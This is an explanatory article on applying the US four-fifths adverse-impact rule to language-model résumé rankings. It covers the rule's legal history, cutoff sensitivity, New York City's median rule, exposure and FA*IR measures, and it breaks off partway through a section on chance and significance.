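# The US four-fifths rule as a test for demographic disparities in résumé rankings by language models

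## What the four-fifths rule says and how language models rank résumés

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb in United States employment law for spotting hiring procedures that disadvantage one group of applicants. It compares the shares of applicants that an employer selects from each race, sex or ethnic group. If one group's share is less than 80% of the highest group's share, federal agencies have generally treated the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whether or not the employer intended it. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces the federal ban on job discrimination.

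Written tests were the main concern at the time, but the Uniform Guidelines also cover interviews, physical requirements and the review of experience or education on application forms. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do that kind of review. Given a job description and a stack of résumés, an LLM can rank the applicants from most to least suitable. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI selection software in general. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has since called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), and the government has moved to withdraw them. Their wording still matters to anyone who uses the 80% line, because they are its source.

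### The text of the rule

The rule appears in section 1607.4(D) of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations and uses two quantities. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are selected. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. That is below 0.8, so the rule indicates adverse impact against women. With 60 men selected, the employer would have had to select 48 women to reach a ratio of 0.8.

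The rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, even if that group is neither the largest nor the historically favored one. In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of questions and answers on the Uniform Guidelines, the agencies give an example in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by 60% gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the agencies find adverse impact only for American Indians. The regulation doesn't address a ratio of exactly four-fifths, but in this example the agencies find no adverse impact at that ratio. The rule compares men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another. Employers have no general duty to compare narrower groups, such as Black women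 and white men, though the agencies warn that the apparent exclusion of such a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

The regulation qualifies the four-fifths threshold, but people who borrow the 0.8 figure often omit the qualifications. The agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The same paragraph of the regulation also allows exceptions, so a ratio above four-fifths can still count as adverse impact and one below it may not.

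A gap too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Statistical significance means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, and practical significance means that the gap is big enough to matter. The agencies give the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record. Suppose nationwide statistics show that this disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, and the impact ratio is about 0.94, well above 0.8. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected and the nationwide sample is very large. Any procedure that selects at least 80% of every group has an impact ratio of at least 0.8, however much the rejection rates differ.

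The same sentence of the regulation covers employers whose actions have discouraged one group from applying, an effect the ratio does not capture because it counts only people who applied.

Conversely, a ratio below four-fifths may not constitute adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If an employer selects 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the rates are 15% and 10% and the ratio is 0.67, the same as in the example with 200 applicants. The agencies would draw no conclusion from only four selections. They may instead consider the procedure's results over a longer period, or its results when other employers used it in the same way in similar circumstances.

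The regulation also allows the agencies to discount a low ratio when special recruiting has made the full set of applicants for a job (the pool) atypical. An employer who advertises widely among a group that seldom applies may attract many more applicants from that group, including many who lack the qualifications. The group's selection rate then drops even though the employer has done nothing to exclude anyone.

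The last clause covers employers who have kept no data. If such an employer also employs fewer people from a group than the labor market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

Under section 1607.4(C), which the agencies call the "bottom line" approach, enforcement starts with the total selection process for a job, from application to hire. The agencies normally examine the parts of that process only if the whole shows adverse impact. A résumé ranker is usually just one part, followed by others such as interviews and reference checks. A ranker could therefore place one group much lower on the list, and if later stages made up the difference, the agencies would ordinarily take no action against the employer.

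### Where the 80% came from

The four-fifths figure is older than the Uniform Guidelines. In 1971 California's Fair Employment Practices Commission appointed a Technical Advisory Committee on Testing to update the state's guidance on employee selection, and the commission published the result in October 1972. A few years later, the American Psychological Association's division for industrial and organizational psychology (Division 14) reproduced the committee's definition in a brief to the Supreme Court, in a case about a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C.

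The California definition of adverse effect required the difference between the groups' rejection rates to be statistically significant at the .05 level, which roughly means that chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. Even then, there was no adverse effect "by definition" if the protected group's acceptance rate was at least 80% of the rate for everyone else. The 80% figure thus began as a safe harbor for employers, and a ratio below it was not enough to show an adverse effect unless the difference was also significant.

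The definition gives no basis for the 80% figure, but the figure was not obviously out of line with court decisions at the time. According to the brief, the narrowest gap that any federal appeals court had found substantial enough was 1.5 to 1, an impact ratio of 0.67. The 80% line is a gap of 1.25 to 1, so it was somewhat stricter on employers than the case law had been.

Psychologists wanted a numerical threshold for adverse impact so that employers would know which selection procedures to validate first. Adverse impact triggered a duty to validate a procedure, that is, to produce evidence that it predicts or measures performance on the job. Validation was slow and expensive. The brief cites one study of about 200 bus drivers that had cost around $400,000, and it estimates that only 200 to 300 people in the country were both qualified to do such work and available for it.

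The Labor Department's contract compliance office endorsed the 80% rule in July 1974. By the end of 1976 the government had two competing sets of guidelines, one from the EEOC and one from the other agencies. The Carter administration pushed for a single position, and on August 25, 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Justice and the Department of Labor published uniform guidelines. Their notice, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978), records that some employers and professionals wanted the basic standard to be a test of statistical significance. Some civil rights groups objected that the rule permitted some unlawful discrimination.

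The agencies rejected both positions. They answered that most employers do not hire or promote enough people into any one job for significance tests to be of much use. With few selections, even a large and real difference between groups will usually not be statistically significant. The agencies therefore reversed California's order of priority, making the ratio the ordinary measure and moving significance into the exceptions.

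In their notice, the agencies described the ratio as "a practical device to keep the attention of enforcement agencies on serious discrepancies" and said it was not a legal definition of discrimination. They had limited staff and many employers to watch, and the ratio helped them choose which ones to examine. In the questions and answers, the EEOC and its partners denied that the rule tolerates "up to 20% discrimination". They said that unlawful discrimination may be present at any ratio, and that the rule only supports an initial inference and a request for more information.

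### The legal claim behind it

The legal theory behind the rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants and employees at a much higher rate, and neither was significantly related to success in the jobs. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbids practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation".

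Lawyers call this a disparate-impact claim. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's account of the current statute, the plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The employer can still lose if the plaintiff shows that an equally effective alternative would reduce the disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

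For an LLM ranker, the first step would be to show that the ranking itself, rather than the interviews after it, produced the gap. The employer would then need evidence that a high rank is related to good job performance. An alternative might be a different model or a longer shortlist.

The impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, and it isn't decisive there. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding in court, where judges give more weight to significance tests. They mainly criticize computer science, where researchers turned the rule into a formula named "disparate impact" and programmers then built it into software for checking AI systems. The formula leaves out the rule's exceptions. It also always divides by the majority group's selection rate, while the regulation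 divides by the highest rate of any group, so the two calculations give different answers when a minority group has the highest rate. The criticism seems right, and it is a good reason to use "adverse impact" for the gap in selection rates and "disparate impact" for the legal claim.

### How a language model puts résumés in order

An LLM takes in text and produces text, along with a probability for each word or word fragment that it might produce next. It has no built-in ranking function, so developers use various methods to rank résumés with it. These methods differ in cost and in what can go wrong.

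The simplest method is to score each résumé alone. The prompt contains the job description, one résumé and an instruction such as "rate this candidate from 0 to 100". The software repeats this for every applicant and sorts the scores. Since no prompt contains more than one résumé, an applicant's score does not depend on who else applied. Models often return round numbers, so a dozen applicants may share a score of 85, and the software then needs another way to order them. Some developers avoid this by asking a yes-or-no question ("Is this candidate suitable?") and using the probability the model assigns to "yes" as a finer-grained score.

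Pairwise comparison needs no absolute scale. The model receives two résumés and picks the better one, and the software builds a ranking from the results, for instance by counting each applicant's wins. Comparing every pair of *n* applicants takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls, which is 4,950 for a pool of 100. Sorting methods that skip most of the pairs need only several hundred. These methods rely on consistent choices, but a model may pick A over B, B over C and then C over A. The choice can also change when the same two résumés appear in the opposite order, so careful developers run each pair in both orders.

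The third approach is to put the whole list into one prompt and have the model return the applicants in order. This takes a single call and lets the model compare every résumé with every other. But a few thousand résumés can exceed what a model accepts at once, so the software then ranks overlapping batches and merges them. The output is also free text, so the model may leave someone out or list someone twice. An applicant's rank can depend on the rest of the list and on where the résumé appears in the prompt.

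Large pools often call for a cheaper step first, retrieval by embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software computes one embedding for the job description and one for each résumé, and then measures how closely each pair aligns, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

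similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. A value near 1 means that the two texts are close. Some systems rank résumés by this value alone. Others pass the top 50 or 100 résumés to an LLM, which reorders them by one of the other methods. Most applicants then never reach the LLM, so examining only its final list will miss how the embedding step changed the pool.

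### What the recruiter sees

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. It also reports that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 were using tools from a single vendor, HireVue. Both figures cover hiring software of every kind, most of it older than LLMs, so they show the size of the market for automated ranking but not LLMs' share of it.

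They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose models score applicants on how they play a set of online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022, and they show in unusual detail how scores become decisions. Any ranker's output has to be turned into decisions somehow, so the data are relevant here even though they involve neither résumés nor LLMs. Each application gets a score between 0 and 1. The standard cutoff is 0.5, with "recommend" above it and "do not recommend" below. Some clients prefer three tiers (red, yellow and green), and others use five.

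On average, the software recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Employers typically rejected the rest, in most cases without a person looking at their applications. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, so the software's recommendations worked as decisions even though they were formally advice. Recruiters with fewer applications appear freer to depart from a ranking. Earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite found that applicants ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time.

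The four-fifths rule is easy to apply to pymetrics because everyone above the 0.5 cutoff counts as selected and everyone below it does not, so each group's selection rate can be calculated directly. When an LLM ranks 2,404 names, the ranking alone does not determine who is selected. The same list can yield very different impact ratios depending on whether the recruiter stops after 20 names or 200.

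In their 1978 notice, the agencies distinguished between using scores to screen out unqualified applicants, to group applicants and to rank them, and warned that ranking is likely to have a greater adverse effect than screening alone. The four-fifths rule requires a count of the people selected from each group. By ranking, the agencies meant hiring the people with the highest scores, so the hires provided that count. An LLM that ranks résumés produces only an order, and a recruiter working from its list may open the first thirty profiles, phone twelve people, interview five and hire one.

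## Turning a ranked list into selection rates

Suppose that 150 men and 150 women apply for a job and an LLM ranks all 300. The recruiter opens the first 30 profiles, which belong to 18 men and 12 women. She phones six men and six women, interviews three men and two women, and hires one of the men. Because the groups are the same size, the impact ratio for women at each stage is the number of women selected divided by the number of men selected. It is 0.67 for opened profiles, 1.00 for phone calls, 0.67 for interviews and 0 for the hire. All four ratios come from one ranking, so anyone who applies the four-fifths rule must first decide which event counts as selection.

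### Which event counts

The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2016) define a selection rate using the applicants who are "hired, promoted, or otherwise selected", which could include those who are shortlisted. The guidelines apply to any procedure that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. Referring an applicant is such a decision, and an earlier choice may also be one if it leads to a hire.

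Some local rules are more explicit. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how to audit automated hiring tools. It defines the selection rate as the rate at which people are chosen "to move forward in the hiring process". In the department's example, 40 of 100 Hispanic women who apply get an interview after the employer uses the tool, so their selection rate is 40%.

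The simplest rule for an LLM ranker is to count an applicant as selected if they appear among the first *k* names. An auditor then needs only the list and each applicant's group. This works well when software enforces the cutoff, as when an embedding step passes the top 100 résumés to the LLM and drops the others. If recruiters can stop wherever they like, *k* is the auditor's guess at where they stop.

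When a score above a fixed cutoff triggers an action, as it did at pymetrics with a cutoff of 0.5, it is natural to count everyone above the cutoff as selected. This is less reliable for LLM scores, because a new model or a reworded prompt can shift every score, and a cutoff of 80 may then select twice as many people as before. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) also found that the direction of the racial gap in GPT-3.5's ratings depended on the choice of cutoff.

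Counting applicants as selected when a recruiter opens their profiles better reflects the ranker's practical effect, because an applicant whose résumé nobody opens has no chance of getting the job. This requires click records, which an employer may not keep. Opening a profile is also weak evidence of selection, since the recruiter may close it after five seconds.

Interviews and hires leave better records, but they combine the model's ranking with the decisions of everyone who acted after it. In the 300-applicant example, the recruiter's phone calls removed the gap the ranker had produced, and her interviews introduced another. Hires are also few, and if there is only one, every group except the hired applicant's has a ratio of zero.

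The denominator should include applicants whom an earlier automated step removed. But the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Uniform Guidelines excludes anyone who withdraws voluntarily at any stage, so the denominator for hires can be smaller than the one for opened profiles.

### Ranking and cutoffs in the Uniform Guidelines

Under section 1607.5(G), if ranking applicants has a greater adverse impact than a suitable pass-fail use of the same procedure, the employer should have enough evidence to support the ranking itself. Evidence that is good enough for pass-fail screening "may be insufficient" for ranking.

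Ranking applicants requires different evidence from using a pass mark because it assumes more. An employer who sets a pass mark assumes only that people above it can do the job and people below it probably can't, while one who ranks assumes that the person in third place is likely to do the job better than the person in thirtieth. Under section 1607.15(C)(7), an employer who ranks applicants using a procedure that samples the content of the job, such as a typing test, should specify the evidence that a higher score is likely to mean better performance. Evidence that applicants whom an LLM scores below 40 mostly lack a required license, for example, would justify rejecting them but not preferring an applicant who scores 91 to one who scores 88.

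Under section 1607.5(H), employers should normally set cutoff scores at a level that is reasonable and consistent with "normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force". This standard is based on competence rather than on how many applicants the employer has time to see. Under the same section, if the employer ranks applicants with a properly validated procedure and those below a higher cutoff have little chance of being hired, the higher cutoff may be appropriate, "but the degree of adverse impact should be considered".

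A recruiter who reads the first 20 of 2,404 ranked résumés has set a cutoff in the second sense, usually without choosing a score. The cutoff falls at the twentieth applicant, so it is higher in a strong pool than in a weak one. Section 1607.5(H) can permit such a cutoff, but only if the ranking has been validated.

These provisions apply only once there is adverse impact to justify. They still matter for the calculation because section 1607.5(G) calls for a comparison between two uses of the same set of scores. An impact ratio can be calculated only for a model combined with a particular way of using its output.

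### The bottom line and *Connecticut v. Teal*

A whole hiring process, which the agencies check first under the "bottom line" approach of section 1607.4(C), can pass the four-fifths rule when one of its parts fails, or fail when they all pass, because impact ratios multiply. If group A is the reference group throughout, and each later stage counts only the people who reached it, then

overall ratio = ratio at the ranking × ratio at the interview × ratio at the offer

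Three stages with ratios of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90 each pass the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails because its ratio is their product, 0.69. A process can also pass when its ranker has a ratio of only 0.70, if the later stages favor group B by a factor of 1.3, which brings the overall ratio to 0.91.

Under the exceptions to section 1607.4(C), the agencies will look at a single step if it helps perpetuate job assignments that stem from earlier discrimination, or if courts or agencies have generally held that the procedure, such as a minimum height requirement, is unrelated to the job in similar circumstances. Neither exception obviously covers an LLM ranker. The agencies can also examine a step in other unusual cases, though the EEOC says only senior officials can decide to do so.

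The agencies describe the policy as prosecutorial discretion, a way to spend limited resources on the worst offenders, and say it "is not a rule of law". It applies to lawsuits and similar proceedings, but the EEOC still had to investigate a charge that an individual filed about one step of a selection process.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the United States Supreme Court rejected employers' use of the bottom line as a defense. Four Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked provisionally as welfare eligibility supervisors for almost two years, but they failed the written examination required to keep the position permanently. Candidates who failed were not considered further. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, which was about 68% of the white pass rate.

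The employees sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 people from the list of those who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, their seniority, and then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative action program. It promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%).

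Black candidates have an impact ratio of 0.68 when selection means passing the examination, but white candidates have the lower rate, with a ratio of 0.59, when it means promotion. Both ratios are below 0.8. Black candidates' overall promotion rate was 1.70 times the white rate, so among those who passed, the state must have promoted Black candidates at about 2.5 times the white rate (0.68 × 2.5 = 1.70).

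Connecticut argued that its final promotion figures were a complete defense. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Title VII forbids employers to classify people in ways that would deprive "any individual of employment opportunities" because of race, and the majority emphasized the word "individual". Promoting other Black candidates did not help the four whom the examination had stopped. The state could still have won by showing that the test measured skills a supervisor needs, but its final figures were no substitute for that evidence.

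Balanced hiring figures therefore do not protect an LLM's ranking from challenge. An applicant ranked 400th whose résumé nobody opened can argue that the ranking excluded her, regardless of who was hired from the top of the list.

The argument may not extend to every ranking, because the Connecticut examination was a pass-fail barrier and a ranking may not be. Justice Powell, in dissent, suggested that the bottom-line defense would survive where an employer combines several measures and none of them alone can eliminate an applicant. A law review note, *Appearance Justice and Bottom Line Defense*, defends that limit on the ground that such processes look less unfair to applicants than a test they must pass. Whether a ranking is a barrier depends on how it is used. If the software hides everyone below 50th place, 50th place is a pass mark. If the recruiter can see the whole list and treats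 rank as one consideration among several, the employer has a better case that no barrier exists. With 2,404 names on the list, though, the recruiter may never reach most of them, so the two arrangements may differ little in practice.

### One list, nineteen cutoffs

A small example shows how much depends on where the recruiter stops. An LLM ranks 20 applicants, 12 from group A and 8 from group B. Group A holds ranks 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17 and 19. Group B holds ranks 3, 6, 9, 11, 14, 16, 18 and 20. If the first *k* applicants go forward, and *a* of them come from A and *b* from B, the impact ratio for B is

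R(*k*) = (*b* / 8) / (*a* / 12)

| Cutoff (*k*) | Selected from A | Selected from B | Rate for A | Rate for B | Impact ratio for B | Four-fifths rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 33% | 13% | 0.38 | below |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 33% | 25% | 0.75 | below |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 58% | 38% | 0.64 | below |
| 11 | 7 | 4 | 58% | 50% | 0.86 | above |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 83% | 63% | 0.75 | below |
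| 16 | 10 | 6 | 83% | 75% | 0.90 | above |

Moving the cutoff from 5 to 6 adds one applicant from B and doubles the ratio. The ranking shows adverse impact at 10, not at 11, and again at 12, because the twelfth applicant is from A. Across cutoffs from 1 to 19, the ratio is below 0.8 at thirteen and above it at six, and the result changes five times as the cutoff increases. An employer who knows everyone's group before choosing the cutoff could interview 11 people instead of 10 and report a ratio of 0.86.

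Part of this variation comes from small numbers, since selecting one more person from B raises that group's selection rate by 12.5 percentage points. But the ratio also is low near the top of the list and tends to rise further down, and it has to reach 1 at the bottom, where everyone is selected. This upward trend remains in large pools.

### Why tight shortlists give lower ratios

Assume that the model's scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) in both groups, with the same spread, and that group B's average is lower by *d* standard deviations. This *d* is the score gap. Measure scores in standard deviations from A's average and put the cutoff at *t*. The share of A above the cutoff is 1 − Φ(*t*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. People in B start from an average that is *d* lower, so they must be *t* + *d* above their own average to get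 in. The impact ratio is therefore

R(*t*) = [1 − Φ(*t* + *d*)] / [1 − Φ(*t*)]

Suppose B's average score is 0.2 standard deviations below A's, which is a small gap. An applicant drawn at random from B then outscores one drawn at random from A about 44% of the time. If the employer selects the top 10% of A, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above A's average and 1.48 above B's. Only 6.9% of B scores above that cutoff, so the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.69.

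| Share of A selected | Share of B selected (gap 0.2) | Impact ratio (gap 0.2) | Gap at which the ratio is exactly 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 86% | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 19% | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The gap between the groups is the same in every row of the third column, yet the ranker passes the four-fifths rule when the employer selects half of group A and fails when the employer selects a quarter. The last column shows the largest gap that passes at each selection rate, which falls from 0.25 at a 50% rate to about a third of that at 1%.

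When scores follow a bell curve, a higher cutoff widens the disparity because the number of people from B for each person from A falls as the score rises. With groups of equal size and a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, there are 98 people from B for every 100 from A at A's average score, but only 62 around the score that 1% of A exceeds. In general, the number from B for each one from A is exp(−*dx* − *d*²/2), where *d* is the gap and *x* is the score, measured in standard deviations above A's average.

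When an employer takes the top 1%, applicants from B really do have only 58% of the chance that applicants from A have, which is what the rule measures. But the ratio depends on the cutoff as well as the ranker. If two employers use the same LLM on similar pools, one can pass the rule and the other fail because one interviews more people. Ratios from different audits are therefore comparable only if the selection rates are close. Pymetrics' software recommended 58.2% of applicants on average, which is toward the end of the table where the rule is easier to pass. A recruiter who reads 24 résumés out of 2,404 selects about 1%, which is the bottom row.

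The figures in the table are sensitive to the assumption that both groups' scores are equally spread out. Suppose the groups have the same average but B's scores are slightly less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.9 compared with 1 for A. The ratio of B's selection rate to A's is then 1.00 when the employer selects half of A, 0.77 at 10% and 0.49 at 1%. If B's scores are more spread out than A's, B has the higher selection rate when the employer selects only the top scorers. LLM scores also cluster on round numbers, so their tails may not follow a bell curve. The table shows what tends to happen, but an auditor who has the actual scores should count how many people in each group are selected.

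### Counting rejections instead

At very lenient cutoffs, the impact ratio stays close to 1 even when one group is rejected much more often than the other. Suppose an LLM screens out only the weakest applicants, and 98% of group A and 96% of group B go through. The impact ratio is 96/98, or 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the rejection rates are 2% and 4%, so applicants from A are rejected half as often as applicants from B. If the four-fifths threshold applied to rejections, the same screen would fail with a ratio of 0.5.

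The regulation compares selection rates, so the official ratio is 0.98. In their arrest-record example, which has the same structure, the agencies relied on the exception for differences that are both statistically and practically significant. Watkins and colleagues note more generally that swapping the favorable outcome for the unfavorable one produces a different metric. A programmer can easily make this swap by accident when deciding which outcome to code as "yes".

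Whether to compare selection rates or rejection rates depends on how the ranker is used. When the software removes a few people from the bottom, the rejection rates show the difference that applicants experience. When it picks a few from the top, the rejection rates show almost no difference. If an employer selects 1% of A and 0.5% of B, the rejection rates are 99% and 99.5%, and their ratio is 0.995. Between these extremes, one ratio can pass the four-fifths rule while the other fails. In the list of 20, a cutoff of 16 gives B a selection ratio of 0.90, but it rejects 2 of 12 from A and 2 of 8 from B, a ratio of 0.67.

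One way to avoid this problem is to use the odds ratio, which divides the number selected by the number rejected in each group, then divides one group's result by the other's. Swapping selection and rejection only inverts the ratio. For the screen with selection rates of 98% and 96%, the odds ratio is (96/4) / (98/2), or 0.49. However, the 80% threshold was written for selection rates, and nobody has given a reason to apply it to odds.

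### New York City's median rule

An auditor may have to test a ranker without knowing where any employer will stop reading. New York City's rule deals with this by fixing the cutoff in advance. For tools that score people, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate":

scoring rate of a group = members of the group who score above the median of the whole sample / all members of the group

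A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median, divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In the department's example, an employer scores 92 men and 76 women for "culture fit". Of the men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. In the same hypothetical data, white applicants have a scoring rate of 37.5% and Hispanic applicants have the highest rate of any racial or ethnic group, 64.2%, so the impact ratio for white applicants is 0.58.

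The rule explicitly covers rankings, and its example is a list of candidates ordered by how well their cover letters match the job, but it has no separate formula for them. The obvious reading is to treat rank as a score, so a group's scoring rate is the share of its members in the top half of the list. In the list of 20, the top half includes 7 of the 12 candidates from A and 3 of the 8 from B, so the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.64.

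Setting the cutoff at the median requires no information about recruiters, allows comparisons between tools, and includes enough people to keep the ratio fairly steady. It also prevents the employer from choosing a flattering cutoff. However, few recruiters working from a long list read half of it.

In the bell-curve model with two groups of equal size, the ratio of selection rates under the median rule is at least 0.8 as long as the score gap is no more than about 0.28. At that gap, the ratio is 0.46 if the employer's cutoff selects the top 1% of A. A ranker can therefore narrowly pass the city's calculation while giving applicants from B less than half the chance that applicants from A have of reaching the shortlist.

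If scores don't follow a bell curve, the impact ratio can show no disparity even when one group holds all the top places. For example, in a ranking of 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group, group A could hold all of the first 20 places while each group holds 250 of the first 500. Both scoring rates would be 50% and the impact ratio would be 1.00, but a recruiter who read only the first 20 résumés would see no one from group B.

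An earlier version of the city's proposal used the average score. Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits* illustrates the problem with an example in which men all score around 50, while women score either about 25 or about 75. Both groups average 50, but the top 20% of candidates are almost all women. The company, which sells such audits, reports that the city changed to the median after people raised concerns about the average at a public hearing. The median also misses this disparity. Half of the women and about half of the men score above 50, so the scoring rates are nearly equal even though almost no men are in the top 20%.

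Ties cause a further difficulty with LLM scores. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants score above 85, 40 score exactly 85 and 30 score below it. The median is 85, and only the 30 people above it count as selected, so the "top half" is really the top 30%. A prompt that produced finer scores could break the ties and bring the share back to 50%. Two audits of the same ranker could then report different ratios with no real change in how it ranks applicants.

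### Reporting several cutoffs

The more direct remedy is to calculate R(*k*) at every cutoff a recruiter might plausibly use. For a pool of 2,404, an auditor might report it at 10, 25, 50, 100 and 250. The range should come from evidence about the employer's practice, such as how many profiles recruiters usually open or how long past shortlists were. If R(*k*) is 0.95 for the first 250 names but 0.50 for the first 25, the median rule would probably miss the disparity.

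Using five cutoffs gives up the simplicity that made the four-fifths rule attractive to the agencies. It produces five ratios for each group, one of which may fall below 0.8 by chance, and no regulation specifies which ratio to use. The auditor should fix the cutoffs beforehand, because picking them after seeing the results would again let the employer choose a favorable number.

A ratio at any single cutoff also treats everyone above it alike. Suppose a shortlist of 50 contains 25 people from each of two equally sized groups, A and B, with everyone from A in the first 25 places. R(50) is 1.00, but a recruiter who works down the list may fill her interview slots before she reaches anyone from B. Adding R(25) to the report reveals the pattern, but only because the groups in this example happen to split at place 25.

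### Weighting the ranks

Computer scientists who study fair ranking have developed measures that use the whole order. One of them is exposure, which gives each rank a weight for the attention it is likely to receive and then compares the groups' average weights. A common choice for the weight at rank *r* is 1/log₂(1 + *r*), so that

exposure of a group = (1 / *n*) × Σ 1/log₂(1 + *r*)

where *n* is the size of the group and the sum runs over the ranks of its members. First place has a weight of 1, third place 0.5 and fifteenth place 0.25. In the list of 20, the average exposure is 0.387 for A and 0.300 for B, and B's ratio is 0.78.

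That single number replaces nineteen cutoffs, and moving one applicant by one place changes it only slightly. It is also closely related to the ordinary impact ratio, because exposure is the selection rate at cutoff *k* if every rank down to *k* has a weight of 1 and every lower rank has a weight of 0. If the weight is instead the probability that a recruiter opens the profile at that rank, exposure is the expected share of the group whose profiles get opened. This version may be the most useful for résumés.

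The exposure ratio depends on a choice of weights that the ratio itself does not show. Replacing the logarithmic weights with 1/*r* makes first place count for much more and lowers B's ratio on the same list from 0.78 to 0.53. The logarithmic weights are also far too flat for a long list. In a pool of 2,404, the first 30 places together carry less than 4% of the total weight, so the result depends almost entirely on candidates whom no recruiter will look at. An auditor can fix this by setting the weights to zero beyond some rank, but that reintroduces the cutoff.

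Prefix tests take another route and check the top of the list at every length. FA*IR, an algorithm published in 2017, uses such a test to build rankings with a minimum presence of a protected group, and an auditor can use the same test on a finished ranking. For each length *k* up to some maximum, let *b* be the number of people from B among the first *k*. The ranking passes if

F(*b*; *k*, *p*) > α for every *k*

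*p* is the minimum share that B should have, and F is the probability of getting *b* or fewer people from B if each of the *k* places went to B independently with probability *p*. The threshold α sets how unlikely a shortage must be for the ranking to fail the test. FA*IR lowers α to allow for the number of list lengths it checks.

With *p* at 0.4, which is B's share of the 20 applicants, and α at 0.1, the list passes FA*IR at every length, even though it falls below four-fifths at thirteen of its nineteen cutoffs. It comes closest to failing at *k* = 8, where B has two people and F is 0.32. If the first five places had all gone to A, F would have been 0.08 and the ranking would have failed. It would still have passed with A in only the first four.

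FA*IR is more lenient than the four-fifths rule on a short list and stricter on a long one, because its result depends on how unlikely a shortage is to arise by chance, not only on how large the shortage is. Take a very large pool that is 40% B. With the same α, FA*IR accepts as few as 34 people from B among the first 100 names, an impact ratio of about 0.77. Among the first 1,000, it requires at least 380, a ratio of about 0.92.

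## Small numbers, chance and significance tests

Unlike FA*IR, the impact ratio makes no allowance for chance. A ratio of 0.67 looks the same whether it comes from ten selections or ten thousand. A ranker that orders candidates at random favors no group, so whenever the impact ratio for its list falls below four-fifths, the result is a false alarm.

### How often a shuffled list fails

Fifty people from group A and 50 from group B apply, and the first ten names on a shuffled list go forward. If five come from each group, the ratio of selection rates is 1. Every other split fails the four-fifths rule, because even six and four gives selection rates of 12% and 8%, a ratio of 0.67.

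The chance of a 5–5 split is a matter of counting. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. There are C(100, 10) possible shortlists, about 17.3 trillion, and a shuffle makes them all equally likely. There are C(50, 5) ways to choose five people from A, or 2,118,760, and the same number for B. Any choice from A can go with any choice from B, so

P(five from each) = C(50, 5) × C(50, 5) / C(100, 10) = 4.49 trillion / 17.31 trillion = 0.26

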